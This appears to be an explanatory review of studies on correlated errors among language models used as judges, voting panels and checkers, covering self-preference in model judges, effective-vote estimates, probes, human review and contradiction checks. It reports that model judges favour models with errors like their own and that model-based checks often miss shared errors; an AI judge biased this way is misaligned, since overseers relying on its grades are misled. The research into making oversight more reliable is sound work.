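A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a weaker model gets those 20 and another 20 wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 they both miss, the judge will mark 72 of the weaker model's answers correct instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found this inflation when they used one model's answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

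Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing an answer key. These judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). These results are correlational, and Goel and colleagues note that testing whether similarity causes the favouritism would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

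### Adding more judges

Using a panel of models helps less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

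effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to that option.

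Repeated answers from one model can mislead in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed batches of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers in a batch agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the rate may differ for newer ones.

The correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. When Chen gave models 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, they never all failed on the same question. Without the answer options, they all failed on 10 of the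 79. Multiple-choice studies may therefore miss many joint failures. But models that all fail can still give different wrong answers, and a checker would notice the disagreement.

### Are the shared errors near misses?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be "closer" to correct and more accurate models may pick those more often. Suppose the correct answer is 12.4, the wrong options are 12.6, 124 and −3, and models choose independently. When two weak models that pick evenly among the wrong options are both wrong, they will give the same answer a third of the time. If two stronger models each pick 12.6 in 80% of their errors and each of the other options in 10%, that rate rises to 66%. Models may therefore agree partly because they pick the same near misses. That would fit the ARC puzzles, where more capable models' wrong rules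 were closer to the correct ones.

Options that tempt people could have a similar effect. In Liu and colleagues' comparison with students, the largest Qwen model's errors matched the students' most common wrong answer 59.3% of the time and their second most common 25.1%, leaving 15.6% for the third. If two models independently chose wrong answers in these proportions on every question, they would pick the same one about 44% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they chose among the three at random.

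Shared errors can also be very far from the target. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on estimating quantities that are hard to know exactly. Depending on the model, 30% to 63% of answers were off by more than a factor of 100.

Different models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but even without this tendency, their errors had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Combining thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question. When copies of a model debated, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared remained. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters,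 so the results may not hold for frontier models.

### Looking inside the models

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, reading their internal activity could provide more independent checks. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They then measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

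| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' answers so that the probes and the models accepted the same number of claims. The probes still reduced false agreement, but almost all of the reduction came from each probe being more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the models' errors. The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on labelled claims and the models were not.

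### Errors that people and models both miss

Whether a person or another model is the better checker depends on what kind of error it is:

| Type of error | Another model | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Common among models, but unlike human errors | Likely to repeat it | Likely to notice it, if they check |
| Humanlike, but particular to one model | May well notice it | May find it plausible |
| Humanlike and common among models | Likely to repeat it | May find it plausible |

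If errors become both more humanlike and more widely shared among models, the last row will grow. People would have a better idea of where to look for errors but might still accept the wrong answers they found there. Models that check other models wouldn't get that benefit, and they would make more of the same errors themselves. The evidence that models are becoming more similar is fairly strong on multiple-choice tests. The evidence that their errors are becoming more humanlike is more mixed, and no study has followed both trends on the same tasks.

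In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, but took that range from a 2014 paper and didn't measure it on these questions.

The figure of 0.77 is also weaker evidence of shared biases than it seems. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose two people each toss a coin to decide whether to answer 40% or 60%, and the outcome is "yes" for half the questions. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96, although their forecasts are unrelated. A high correlation means that averaging the forecasts would help little,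 but it doesn't show that the models reason alike.

Spiro also compared how much the models and Metaculus users overestimated probabilities in five subject areas. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models' shared biases were also human ones. But with only five areas, that correlation could be due to chance, and on questions resolved after the release it was −0.28.

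### Making checkers fail on different cases

Combining models from different developers is the most obvious remedy, but it has had little effect so far. In the probe experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers. Early vision networks with different designs also made very similar errors.

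Choosing models by how differently they write works somewhat better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to compare 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. Two answers that share patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they used this measure to choose varied groups of five models. By majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, and slightly more right ones.

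Variety can also reduce accuracy if it brings in weaker models. In Chen's tests, majority votes among three models of unequal quality were on average less accurate than the best of the three. But when the models were similarly accurate, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points. Training models on deliberately different data might make them more independent, but none of these studies trained models that way.

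Using human judges can make the checks more independent. Kohli estimates that a panel of people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. For that estimate, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pooled answers to each question, without following individual people. The answer key was also the majority view of those same people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges shared a bias: their ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself. Human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

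Review by both people and models can therefore catch errors that a panel of models would miss, as it did when researchers combined diagnoses from doctors and models. But a reviewer who asks a model for its opinion first may adopt its error, and then the human check is no longer independent.

Checkers don't need to be independent when they check answers against outside facts, for example by running a program, looking up a cited case or measuring the quantity in question. The study of Colombian law recommends using better models or grounding answers in sources instead of relying on consensus.

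When no outside source is available, checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. On three of the datasets, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes". The check misses consistent errors. If both models accept that 61 is more than 72 and reject that it is less, they pass the check, and someone has to compare the numbers to find the error.
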